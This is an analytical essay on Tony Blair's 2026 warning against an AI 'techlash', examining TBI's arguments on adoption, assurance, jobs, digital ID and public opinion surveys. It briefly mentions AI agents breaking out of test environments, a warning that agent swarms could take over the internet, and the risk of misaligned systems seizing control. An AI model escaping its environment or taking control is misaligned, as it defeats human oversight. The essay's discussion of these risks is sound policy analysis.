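# Tony Blair's September 2026 warning against an AI "techlash", and the evidence for it

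## What Blair said in September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Tony Blair, prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, warned governments not to give way to a "techlash" over artificial intelligence (AI), meaning public and political hostility to the technology and the companies behind it. The warning accompanied new work from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the think tank and government adviser that Blair founded and leads. TBI argued that political leaders in Britain and the United States face growing pressure to hold AI back, and that their countries may lose growth and security if they yield. It also called for much more independent testing of AI, and for a remodelled state that uses it more.

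### The papers and their wording

Blair wrote the foreword to the main paper, *Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State*, in which the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) calls for a stronger centre of government to drive new technology through the whole state. TBI's website lists it next to *AI-Assurance Ecosystems*. AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can judge whether to trust them. The site gives no date for the assurance paper, but TBI's publications page, *Shaping policy & debate*, listed neither paper on 11 September and both by 22 September. Press coverage on 21 September already described TBI's "latest reports" and a call for independent assurance, so the assurance paper was very probably out by then and may have appeared some days earlier.

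City AM, a London business newspaper, opened its report, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026), by saying that slowing adoption "could leave countries poorer and less secure". These are the reporter's words, printed without quotation marks, and they condense slightly different statements by TBI and Blair.

TBI's statement is the more cautious. According to Koopman, the institute warned that "doing less" could harm growth and a country's security in the long run. The phrase is vague, since it could mean fewer data centres, fewer AI tools in hospitals or less public money for research, which would have very different effects. The announcement on TBI's site had a sharper title, to the effect that growing concerns about AI safety must not stop governments keeping pace.

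Blair's own wording was stronger and drew on history. He wrote that countries that failed to absorb major technological shifts had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage", and that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it". In *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Harding (2026) quoted the phrase about disadvantage as the fate of politicians who do not adapt. The headline's focus on intelligence work gives some idea of what "less secure" means in City AM's summary.

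Blair's sentence and the newspaper's differ more than they seem to. Ignoring a technology is much more drastic than slowing it. A country that adopts AI three years after its neighbours has not ignored it, and may learn little from the history of countries that missed industrialisation altogether. The two sentences also make different comparisons. "Disadvantage" compares a country with other countries, while "poorer" could mean poorer than its rivals or poorer than it would otherwise have been. A country can grow every year and still be poorer in both of those senses.

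Blair's argument also depends heavily on the word "compounding", which fits only if being behind this year makes a country grow more slowly next year as well. Suppose, for illustration, that one economy grows by 2 per cent a year and another, which has held a technology back, grows by 1.5 per cent. The slower economy is about 9 per cent behind after twenty years and about 18 per cent behind after forty. If the cautious country instead adopts the technology late and then grows as fast as its rival, its shortfall stays at the same percentage, or shrinks if latecomers can copy cheaply.

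The Tony Blair Institute had already made that claim in July in *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), a commentary that anticipates much of the September argument. It argued that missing a technological revolution leaves lasting gaps in productivity, industrial capacity, investment and skilled talent, and that these gaps compound. For example, skilled people move to where the work is, which gives the next firm a reason to follow them. Whether AI works this way is an empirical question.

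### The fortnight before

The papers came out after two bad weeks for the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for three years at Anthropic, quit and accused developers of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon objected to a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed on the weekend before Blair's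 warning. Huang called forecasts that humanity will die out before the end of the decade "not grounded in science", and wanted developers to go "as fast as we can" so long as safety did not suffer. Two days after the warning, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions over AI. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, connected this position with Britain's plans for its G20 presidency.

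TBI had already made its argument about the techlash in a July commentary, almost two months before Coxon resigned. The September papers were therefore not simply a reply to Coxon or Amodei, though the announcement's title suggests they were.

### Techlash, adoption and frontier development

Journalists adopted the word "techlash" in the late 2010s to describe public anger at Facebook, Google and other large internet companies. TBI uses it to describe the public mood about AI, and wrote in July that fear of AI now outweighs optimism across many advanced economies. One example it gives is the March Against the Machines in London in February 2026, which drew hundreds of protesters, up from a few dozen at a protest by the same organisers a year before. That is still a small crowd for a city of about nine million, and opinion surveys are a better measure of the public mood.

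TBI's July commentary concludes that the techlash is a sign that governments have yet to prove they can manage the transition, not a rejection of technology. That reading is convenient for TBI, which advises governments on managing transitions, though it may be right. TBI accepts that many of the underlying worries are legitimate, including those about jobs, energy and the concentration of AI in a few firms.

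People other than AI enthusiasts also use the word "techlash". In April 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, warned the government that it risked a techlash unless it showed who benefits from AI. Roa Powell, a senior research fellow at IPPR, thought that people were worried "for good reason" and wanted AI to work for the public, "not just for a handful of companies". TBI would win people over mainly by visibly improving public services, while IPPR puts more weight on who gains from AI.

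Hostility to AI can lead a government to slow adoption or frontier development. Adoption is the use of existing AI by firms, public bodies and individuals. Frontier development is the building of AI models more capable than any that exist. In the spring of 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italian users for about four weeks. This slowed adoption in Italy, while OpenAI's research in California went on as before. A legal cap on the computing power a company may use to train a new model would instead slow frontier development. A hospital or law firm could keep using this year's models, but next year's would arrive later.

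Amodei's request concerns frontier AI. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, White summarised the reasoning as a concern that models' capabilities are advancing faster than existing safeguards and governance can handle. This reasoning does not require companies to stop using the AI they already have.

TBI's own example of a blunt response to public anger is a data-centre moratorium, a temporary official halt on approving or connecting new data centres. This can restrict both the development of AI and its use, because data centres train new models and also run existing ones for customers. TBI cites the grid constraints around Dublin, which were meant to pause new connections for several years, and a proposal by American legislators for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Irish firms can use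 a model that runs in another country, so the limits around Dublin probably reduce investment in Ireland more than access to AI. American AI companies do much of their training at home, so a national halt there would constrain the development of frontier models as well as the supply of AI to users.

As City AM reported it, Blair's warning is about adoption, while Coxon and Amodei were talking about the most capable models. A person could agree with all three, and British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came close to doing so in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee wants Britain to spread AI throughout its economy and society, but it also believes the most capable models are advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. It examines gaps in the present rules, including the lack of a "power to stop". The committee sees the two matters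 as connected because it thinks people will not take up AI they do not trust, and that incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments have damaged that trust.

TBI distinguishes less clearly between developing frontier AI and adopting it. Its September announcement contrasted safety worries, which were then mostly about frontier AI, with the need for governments to keep pace. In July it wrote that frontier development will continue whatever any single country decides, and also that leadership at the frontier will be necessary to protect national interests. The first claim is fair for Ireland and probably for Britain. It is much less obviously true for the United States, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, and TBI's warning covered American leaders too. TBI has been more specific about Britain. While Keir Starmer was prime minister, Computing's *AI scepticism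 threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reported that Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, saw the country's best hope in adopting AI rather than building its own models.

### Blair's record on AI

Blair's case for speed goes back at least to *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a joint report with William Hague, who led the Conservative opposition to Blair's government from 1997 to 2001. The report ranked AI with the internal combustion engine, electricity and the internet. It called for the planned increase in Britain's computing capacity to be ten times larger, and for new resources on the scale of HS2, the country's high-speed railway project. It also warned that Britain risked never catching up if it did not improve quickly, the same argument about compounding disadvantage that Blair made in 2026.

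The same report puts more emphasis on the technology's dangers than Blair's later slogans would suggest. The risks it lists include biased hiring algorithms, unemployment, the design of nerve agents and, at the extreme, the possibility that badly aligned systems smarter than humans might seize "ultimate control". Blair and Hague proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, which would in time act as the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. They wanted access to larger amounts of computing power to come with extra requirements to demonstrate responsible use, which would mildly restrain frontier development. They also wanted the government's new taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, to report directly to the prime minister. The taskforce later grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body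 that tests advanced AI models.

Blair's call for independent testing in September 2026 was therefore not a concession to that month's alarm, but the emphasis has changed since 2023, when the testing was meant to inform a regulator. The new assurance paper's subtitle gives the aim as "confident adoption of safe AI", which makes testing a way to get more people to use the technology.

In July 2024, five days after Labour won the general election, Blair told TBI's annual conference that there was "only one game changer", harnessing the technological revolution. Clarke (2024), reporting the speech for Politico, described a close-knit group of Blairite ministers taking this vision into government. He also asked whether AI was the cure-all for ailing services and a stagnant economy that Blair believed it to be. Blair's message to the new ministers was that there had never been "a better time to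 govern" (Villegas, 2024).

Blair and Marc Warner argued against delay even more plainly in their foreword to *Governing in the age of AI*, from the same year. They called investing in AI "low-risk, high-reward" for the most part, and added that inaction might cost even more. Warner was the head of Faculty, an AI company whose customers include government departments. "Low-risk" seems at odds with the dangers listed in 2023. The two are consistent if the foreword is about the risk to a government's budget and the 2023 report is about the risks of the technology itself, but someone who read only the foreword would be unlikely to guess that Blair had earlier put his name to a warning about machines taking control.

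Blair wrote in September that leaders should not ask whether AI is good or bad, because it is "simply the thing: the defining technological reality of our age". He had already used almost the same words by May, when Walsh (2026) quoted and mocked them in *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable*, a column for the Irish site TechCentral. Walsh called the pressure that politicians feel to spread AI through public life "a self-generated hallucination". Walsh has a point. If governments hurry because influential people tell them that everyone else is hurrying, their hurry is not evidence for or against a gain from AI.

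### What the institute does and who pays for it

As well as publishing, TBI works directly with governments. *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a short profile on an Asian Development Bank site, describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders around the world on strategy, policy and delivery, and on the use of technology in all three. In *Accelerating the Future*, TBI reports that it brokered trials between Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, and the governments of Rwanda, Malawi and Zambia. Some governments pay for TBI's advice, so when it urges states to build up their capacity to use AI, it is recommending the kind of work it is paid to do.

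TBI's best-known donor is Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to companies and governments. The Larry Ellison Foundation gave TBI about $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and pledged roughly $218 million more, according to an investigation published in September 2025 by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman. Critics see a conflict of interest because TBI advises governments on technology and depends heavily on a man whose company sells it to them. TBI rejects the charge and says its policy work is independent of its donors.

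Oracle stands to gain if governments put more of their work through AI, because they would need more of the data storage and computing it sells. That is a good reason to look hard at what TBI might leave out, such as unflattering studies, running costs or cheaper ways to get the same result. It may also help explain why the institute writes about AI as much as it does. But Ellison's donations to TBI have no bearing on whether countries that adopt a technology late fall behind.

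Motives are a poor guide in this dispute because nearly everyone in it has a stake in the outcome. Huang, who wants AI development to move fast, sells the chips. Amodei wants frontier development to slow down, but he runs one of the leading companies, and a slowdown that bound everyone might help it keep its lead. The MPs on the Commons committee also want AI to spread through the economy, and they do not answer to Ellison.

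Readers can learn more from a report's method than from its funding. In 2024 TBI published an estimate that AI could save the British public sector £40 billion through productivity gains. Shearer and Davies recall in the political journal Renewal that critics ridiculed the figure. TBI's researchers had used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to assess which public-sector tasks AI could help with, and based the estimate on its output. They had not timed anyone doing the work with and without AI. Readers of the report could see that weakness without knowing who had paid for it.

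## The argument for not slowing adoption

Blair's September warning states a conclusion and adds a little history. Most of the reasoning is in the commentary on the techlash that the Tony Blair Institute published on 15 July 2026. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will keep advancing whatever any single country decides.
2. A country that misses a major technology falls behind those that take it up, and the gap widens over time.
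3. Blunt restrictions, such as bans and moratoriums, slow adoption without curing the worries behind them.
4. A government can spread AI widely and keep its risks in check at the same time.
5. So governments should adopt AI with confidence and govern the transition, instead of holding the technology back.

TBI kept to this position in September. Koopman reported that it wanted governments neither to leave AI companies unchecked nor to slow AI sharply. TBI states most of its premises outright, but it more or less assumes that a government can spread AI and control it at the same time. Its proposed remedies are meant to make that possible.

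### Whether any country can stop AI

The Tony Blair Institute wrote in July that "individual countries cannot stop this transition." Places that restricted AI development would provide a test. The claim would be right if researchers and data centres moved abroad and the best models still came out on schedule, and wrong if one country's restriction delayed the best models everywhere. It clearly holds for most countries, because they have no frontier developer to restrict. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee note that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

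That also means two governments could do together what neither can do alone. The think tank Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs Washington and Beijing on board. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it would like to see in 2027. TBI's premise is about countries acting alone, so it gives no reason not to try for such a treaty, though the treaty may well fail. Blair's warning about "disadvantage" gives no reason either, because it compares a country with its rivals. If the rivals slow down together, none falls behind the others, though all go without whatever faster progress would have brought.

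Even if no treaty comes and AI advances regardless, a country could still have good reason to slow its own use. No country can stop Meta from developing social media, yet Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025. Whether that was wise depends far more on how it affects Australian children than on Meta's plans for the rest of the world.

If anything, steady progress abroad reduces what a buyer loses by waiting. A hospital that delays buying an AI system for a year will probably find a better one, and can learn from the mistakes of hospitals that bought early. It does lose a year of benefits and whatever its staff would have learned from using the system. That loss could be large, but its size doesn't depend on whether AI is inevitable. The case against slowing adoption therefore rests mostly on the claim that the losses from delay compound.

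Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of *Empire of AI*, rejects the claim that AI's spread is inevitable. In May 2026 Blair published an essay on Britain's future in which he called governing in the age of AI "the principal challenge" for politicians, and also an opportunity. Hao agreed about the challenge on a British podcast that week, according to The News Agents' *How the tech bros of AI are breaking our democracy* (2026). But in her book she argues that AI companies have used the sales pitch around their technology to extract immense resources for their own profit. Baggs and Goodall, in *The chilling truth about the AI industry*, summarise her reply to Blair as saying that he is wrong that people have no choice but to let AI into their lives, and that they should worry more about the industry's unchecked growth. In June she again compared AI companies to empires, on the New Statesman's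 *No Mr Blair, AI will not save us* (2026). On this view, the companies need vast amounts of land, minerals, water, data and other people's work. Hao has interviewed content moderators in poorer countries who were traumatised by the job.

Hao is right to ask who gains from the belief that AI is unstoppable. A company that wants a planning permit or a grid connection will get one more easily if ministers think the technology is coming anyway. Governments have some leverage because they control much of what AI companies need, including land, water, power and public data. A government acting alone has much less, since a company can build in another country. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

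The podcast's title is a better answer to Blair's slogans than to TBI's commentary, which says AI is no "silver bullet" for public services and warns leaders against overselling it. Hao's point about moderators and water is harder for TBI to answer, because TBI counts what a country gains or loses by using AI and leaves out people elsewhere who are harmed by its production. Hao doesn't reject all AI. In August she told the Indian magazine The Caravan that she would replace the present industry with locally developed systems (*The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local*, 2026). A country could follow that advice and still adopt plenty of AI, but less of it would come from California.

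### Whether the gap compounds

Economists can test the claim about compounding with records of when each country first used a technology and how widely people used it afterwards. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, and the intensity of use is how widely the country then uses it. With AI, a country can have no adoption lag and still have a low intensity of use. For example, a chatbot may reach Portugal on the same day as the United States, but Portuguese firms may use it half as much as American firms do.

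The historical evidence supports Blair's claim only if it shows that countries that adopted earlier technologies late, or used them little, grew more slowly for decades rather than staying a fixed distance behind. It must also show that late adoption caused the slower growth. Poor countries often adopt technologies late because they are poor, so a correlation between late adoption and low income is weak evidence that late adoption slows growth.

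British politicians who make the argument often turn to history. In November 2026, the Labour MP Liz Kendall wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that Britain led the industrial revolution and reaped the benefits, but then failed to grasp the opportunities of the internet and fell behind. The internet is an awkward example for an argument about adoption, because Britons took to online shopping and banking early and in great numbers. Britain does lack a company the size of Google, so if it fell behind, it did so more by failing to build the industry than by failing to use the technology.

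The Tony Blair Institute's argument about lasting gaps has the same problem, since industrial capacity, investment and skilled workers mostly gather around the firms that make a technology. An accountancy firm in Leeds that subscribes to an American chatbot may save time, but it doesn't attract a cluster of AI engineers to the city. The claim that advantages compound is therefore most plausible for frontier development, but the institute uses it to argue for adoption, at least in Britain.

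TBI can reply that using a technology well takes practice. Firms have to reorganise work, clean up their records and train people, so a firm that began three years ago may be better placed to use the next model than one that begins today. This learning could compound even in a country that builds no models. Workplace data can show whether it does.

TBI's own advice to poorer countries offers some evidence against compounding. In *Delivering AI Impact*, the institute tells low- and middle-income countries that they are "uniquely positioned" to gain from AI in government because they have fewer old computer systems and procedures to unwind, and that they can leapfrog slower-moving states. If so, having missed much of the last wave of government computing has become an advantage. TBI could fairly say that those countries must still adopt AI to benefit, and soon. But its advice is hard to reconcile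 with the claim that missing a technology leaves a lasting handicap.

Adoption also raises a security problem, because a state that runs its tax office and hospitals on foreign models gains capability but becomes dependent on a supplier. TBI addressed this in January in a press release headed *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026). The paper behind it defines sovereignty as the ability to act strategically rather than self-sufficiency, and proposes a framework called "Control, Steer, Depend" to help governments identify and use their strengths in AI. Blair said that countries that deploy AI widely and negotiate their place clearly "will not see their sovereignty eroded". That seems too confident, because a supplier or its government can change the terms even if a country has negotiated well. By including "Depend" in the framework's name, TBI acknowledges more openly than Blair did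 that most countries will have to depend on someone.

### Restrictions and the worries behind them

The Tony Blair Institute claims that blunt restrictions slow adoption and leave people as worried as before. These claims need separate evidence. A researcher would need to compare AI use before and after a ban with use in similar places that had none, and to survey people's worries repeatedly in both. The institute relies mainly on the example of nuclear power, where it believes public anxiety and reactive decisions after accidents led to decades of stagnation. Even if that history is right, it is more relevant to the harm restrictions do than to whether they reduce public worry.

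Some restrictions address the worry that prompted them. If people near a proposed data centre fear that the local grid cannot cope, a pause on new connections protects the grid while engineers expand it. The pause does not help a translator who fears for her job. TBI's criticism is fair when a government limits data centres in response to general unease about AI, but much less so when people were objecting to the data centres themselves.

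TBI accepts that decisive action is sometimes necessary, and wants governments to intervene in "clearly defined, high-risk contexts", such as children's safety online, sexual images made without consent, and fraud that uses AI. It calls this a "yes, and" approach. It doesn't give a test for telling a blunt measure from a targeted one. A reasonable test would be whether the measure also stops uses that nobody complains about. A rule against software that rejects job applicants without human review affects only hiring, whereas a general halt on computing capacity would affect the software that reads cancer scans as well as the software that makes fake nudes.

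Blair's line that governments cannot protect themselves from AI "by ignoring it" has almost no bearing on regulation, because regulators have to pay close attention to what they regulate. Kendall says the choice is between shaping AI and "being left at its mercy", but most AI regulation, including rules that slow some uses down, is an attempt to shape it. To show that a particular rule is a mistake, critics have to show that it does more harm than good, and the history of countries that missed industrialisation isn't enough to show that.

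The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further and treats regulation as a condition of adoption, because it thinks adoption depends on trust. If it is right, more regulation could speed up AI adoption. The MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, liability and redress when things go wrong, and protection for whistleblowers. They propose a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

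That won't be true of every rule. A requirement that takes a small company a year to meet delays the benefits of its product by a year, and large companies can absorb the cost more easily. The committee's argument is strongest for rules that give buyers information they could not get themselves, such as whether a tool has failed elsewhere. TBI shares much of this reasoning about trust. The main difference is that it wants to build trust through assurance and competent administration, and thinks "not every country requires a comprehensive legislative framework".

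### AI assurance

Of the remedies it proposes, the Tony Blair Institute's case depends most on assurance, which would let governments move fast without taking AI companies at their word. The institute wants institutions and a market that can test systems, certify their performance, audit risks, check compliance and make clear who is accountable. It says people need to know that someone has tested the AI used in hiring, health care, welfare, policing, education, finance and public administration, and need redress when it fails. It hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to show that they are trustworthy.

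The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) already sets out a plan for part of this. If a council wants software to rank applications for housing, the developer or the council can test it, or either can hire an outside firm to do so. That firm might check whether the software gives similar rankings to equally needy applicants from different ethnic groups. It could measure this using ISO/IEC 24027, an international standard on bias in AI systems, which the British Standards Institution uses in its own algorithm-auditing service.

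Another organisation might certify the developer against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. It would look at who is responsible for what in the company's AI work and how the company deals with risks. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, checks whether the certifiers are competent and impartial. When the roadmap came out in September 2025, UKAS was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is useful, but a well-managed company can still sell a biased ranking tool.

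The government considered three ways to raise the quality of the assurance firms themselves.

| Route | What an outside body checks | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional certification or registration | Whether an individual has the skills to assure AI | The training and qualifications hardly exist yet |
| Process certification | Whether a method, such as a bias audit, is sound | Certification is slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
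| Accreditation | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial | There are few standards to accredit against |

The government chose to begin with the auditing profession and hold off on certifying audit methods. One reason came from cybersecurity, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average. An AI company can replace its model more than once in that time. The government's plan also left out the certification of AI products. The council would therefore learn something about the people who audited its housing software, and perhaps about their methods, but the software itself would not be officially certified.

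The government's plan is small compared with what TBI expects assurance to achieve. The government counted 524 companies in the assurance market in 2024, worth about £1 billion to the economy. The plan's main new funding was an £11 million innovation fund, about 1 per cent of that amount. The government projects that the market will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider AI adoption. Since assurance is supposed to help remove those barriers, the forecast partly depends on the policy succeeding.

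The UK government acknowledged that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. It also cited a World Privacy Forum study which suggested that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, set up the promised consortium to build the profession. One of its first jobs is to write a voluntary code of ethics. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the field still had no agreed competency framework, clear career paths or professional body, and that practitioners were largely working things out for themselves.

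The obvious objection is that voluntary assurance will be weak, and there is already evidence for it. Few companies are asking for outside checks. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* attributes this partly to a lack of clear expectations from regulators and partly to companies' limited awareness. Customers are least likely to request monitoring of systems already in use, when an AI agent acting for a firm could do damage that no test foresaw. Auditors also depend on the audited company for information. Some checks need only documents, but others need access to the model's inner workings, and the government found that companies often hold back for fear of exposing trade secrets. Secure enclaves can help by letting an auditor test a model without being able to copy it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted them, but they only work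 if the company agrees to take part.

An assurance firm may be judging its own customer's product, and it may lose business if it fails too many products. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company that has caused harm could cite its certificate as proof that it took care. An earlier UK government report better described the purpose of assurance as giving those who need to trust AI the evidence to justify that trust. Sometimes the evidence should make people trust a product less, so an assurance industry that never slows a product down is probably not doing its job.

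The best reply I know of to the voluntary problem uses the government's power as a customer.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set the requirements for assurance in sensitive areas such as critical national infrastructure, that UKAS certify the firms that meet them, and that public procurement create the demand for assurance. Developers that wanted public contracts would then have to submit to the tests, without Parliament first having to pass a law. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, which now covers the security risks of advanced AI but not, for example, housing software. Procurement also gives the government no leverage over a private employer's hiring software, or over a frontier model that its developer has yet to release. AISI has access to unreleased models only with their developers' consent, which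 is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory powers. TBI includes "regulatory oversight" in its description of assurance, so it could accept such powers without giving up its argument.

### Help for displaced workers

The Tony Blair Institute says the scale and timing of AI's effects on jobs are uncertain, but that if governments carry on as they are, unemployment will probably rise, wealth will become more concentrated and income-tax revenue will fall. It therefore wants a "credible labour-transition programme" to begin before the disruption is visible, and asks governments to test policies and refine them as evidence comes in. It mentions education, training, and changes to tax and redistribution, but doesn't choose among them or estimate their costs.

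The price matters because the programme would need money just as tax revenue, its usual source, shrank. The former cabinet minister Darren Jones raised the same danger on the day of Blair's warning, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). He warned that if automation removes jobs faster than new ones appear, tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise. At 2025–26 rates, an employee in England on £35,000 brings in about £10,800 a year in income tax and national insurance, including the employer's share. If software replaces that employee, the Treasury loses that money and may also have to pay benefits.

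TBI can rightly answer that there is more to tax if AI makes the economy larger, but the gain would come as profits rather than wages, and some of those profits would go to American suppliers. A government would have to change what it taxes, which is politically much harder than setting up training courses.

TBI's forecast also supports one of the better arguments for slowing adoption. If rapid adoption is likely to put people out of work, slower adoption gives them more time to retrain or retire. How much time they gain depends on the job. A British design studio that avoids AI may lose its clients to a foreign one that uses it, so holding back would not protect the designers' jobs for long. A council's benefits office has no foreign competitor, so the council could spread the change over ten years. Taxpayers would pay for the delay, and claimants would lose out if the AI would have served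 them better.

### Visible uses in public services

TBI thinks people will accept AI when it improves something they deal with often. It advises governments to start with a few narrow uses that work on top of existing systems, need no structural reform and raise no difficult ethical questions. These uses should be ready to deploy, and the public should be able to see that AI made the difference. An assistant that answers routine questions about council tax at any hour would probably qualify, but software that decides who gets disability benefit would not.

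This is sensible advice for avoiding scandals, but it limits what the early successes can prove. Quick answers to council-tax questions don't show whether the same government can use AI fairly in policing or welfare, where the stakes are higher, and they won't reassure someone who is worried about redundancy. The public will also blame AI for every failure if it credits AI with every improvement.

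The argument is also in tension with the Tony Blair Institute's own diagnosis. The same commentary recommends uses of AI that governments can add to existing systems, but also warns that "layering AI onto broken systems will expose cracks in government". TBI's answer is to start with quick successes, which would earn ministers the political capital for deeper reform that replaces the broken systems. That could work, but a minister who has already had good headlines may see less reason to start an expensive project to rebuild databases when the benefits will arrive under a successor.

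### A stronger centre with shared identity and data

The deeper reform is the stronger centre of government in TBI's main September paper. The practical reason to want one is that government departments hold separate records in separate formats, buy technology separately and often cannot tell whether two records belong to the same person. All of these problems affect an AI system that has to work across departments. In a summary on its *Reimagined State* page, TBI warns that without sound data governance AI may expose the state's dysfunctions instead of fixing them.

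Digital identity is the institute's usual answer to the matching problem. One of its examples is help with energy bills, where the state has to connect its data on incomes and homes to send money only to households that need it. TBI argues that a digital ID would let the state do this and avoid the costly mistakes of past crises. In July it added that digital ID would make it easier to verify people online and give them more control over their data.

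Many people fear the reverse, that a single identity system will give the state more control over them and give hackers a single target. Blair met this resistance when his government legislated for national identity cards in 2006, and the coalition that took office in 2010 scrapped them. A scheme intended to make AI in government work could easily add to the distrust that TBI wants to reduce. Separate databases, strict limits on who may look up what, and a log that lets citizens see who has viewed their records would ease some of the fear, but would make the system somewhat less convenient for officials.

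A strong centre also fits poorly with how the United Kingdom divides power. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments run their own health services and schools, so a prime minister's order that every hospital adopt a system would apply only in England. Hospitals even identify patients differently, using an NHS number in Leeds and a Community Health Index number in Glasgow. The UK government therefore only partly controls several of the services where TBI expects AI to help most.

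The best answer is for central government to set common standards and leave existing systems in place. Estonia does something like this with X-Road, a shared exchange layer that lets public bodies request data from one another while each keeps its own records. The UK's four governments could agree on formats, security and permissions without agreeing on who is in charge. This would take longer than an order from Downing Street, because the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments would each have to consent, and any of them might prefer to wait to see how the English system performs.

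## Opinion surveys: how people see AI

In Britain and the United States, more people worry about AI than welcome it, and American opinion became more negative in the year before Blair's warning. That is enough to call it a techlash. It is harder to tell how strongly people feel and what they want governments to do. Pollsters have mostly asked about the pace of AI development, regulation and the harm people expect. Few have asked whether hospitals or employers should use less AI, the outcome Blair warned against.

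### The Tony Blair Institute's British poll

The Tony Blair Institute's main British figures all come from one survey, published in September 2025 in *What the UK Thinks About AI*. Ipsos, a polling company, asked 3,727 people aged 16 and over between 30 May and 4 June 2025 whether they saw AI more as a risk or more as an opportunity in several areas. For the British economy, 39 per cent chose risk (Computing reported 38 per cent) and 20 per cent chose opportunity. The other 41 per cent chose neither.

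In its July 2026 commentary, the Tony Blair Institute wrote that 45 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and only 16 per cent as an opportunity. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* lists the 45 per cent among the findings of the same 2025 survey, so the figures don't show a trend. In that one week of 2025, people were more worried about AI's effect on society than on the economy. They were even more worried about national security, with 59 per cent seeing AI as a risk to it. That is awkward for Blair, who has to persuade the public that using too little AI would make the country less safe.

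The sample is good because Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected addresses, and lends a tablet with a data connection to people without internet access. An ordinary online panel would miss these people, who are probably among the least likely to use AI.

The question is weaker than the sample, because someone can call AI a risk and still expect it to do more good than harm. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, an earlier UK government survey, asked instead what effect people expected AI to have on society. About four in ten adults expected a positive effect and three in ten a negative one. Opinion may have become more negative between the two surveys, but the different wording probably explains a good part of the gap in results.

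### Trust in India, Nigeria and China

TBI contrasts Western worry with much higher trust in AI in emerging economies: 76 per cent in India, 79 per cent in Nigeria and 68 per cent in China. The Nigerian figure matches a country summary, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the other two very probably come from the same research. Their full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The figures were therefore about a year and a half old when TBI used them.

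"Trust AI" also describes the survey questions only loosely. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, so a national figure mixes trust in chatbots with trust in software that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

A bigger problem is that matching each country's online panel to its population by age, gender and region, as the researchers aimed to do, does not make it representative in other ways. Across all 47 countries, half the respondents had a university education. In India and Nigeria, 92 per cent of respondents used AI at least every few months, which cannot be true of Nigeria's whole population, since a great many people there are not online.

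The effect on the headline figure could be large. If half of a country's adults are offline and only 40 per cent of those offline adults would trust AI, a survey that finds 79 per cent trust among people online would overstate the national figure by almost 20 points. The error would be much smaller in Germany, where nearly everyone is online, so the method probably exaggerates the gap between the two countries.

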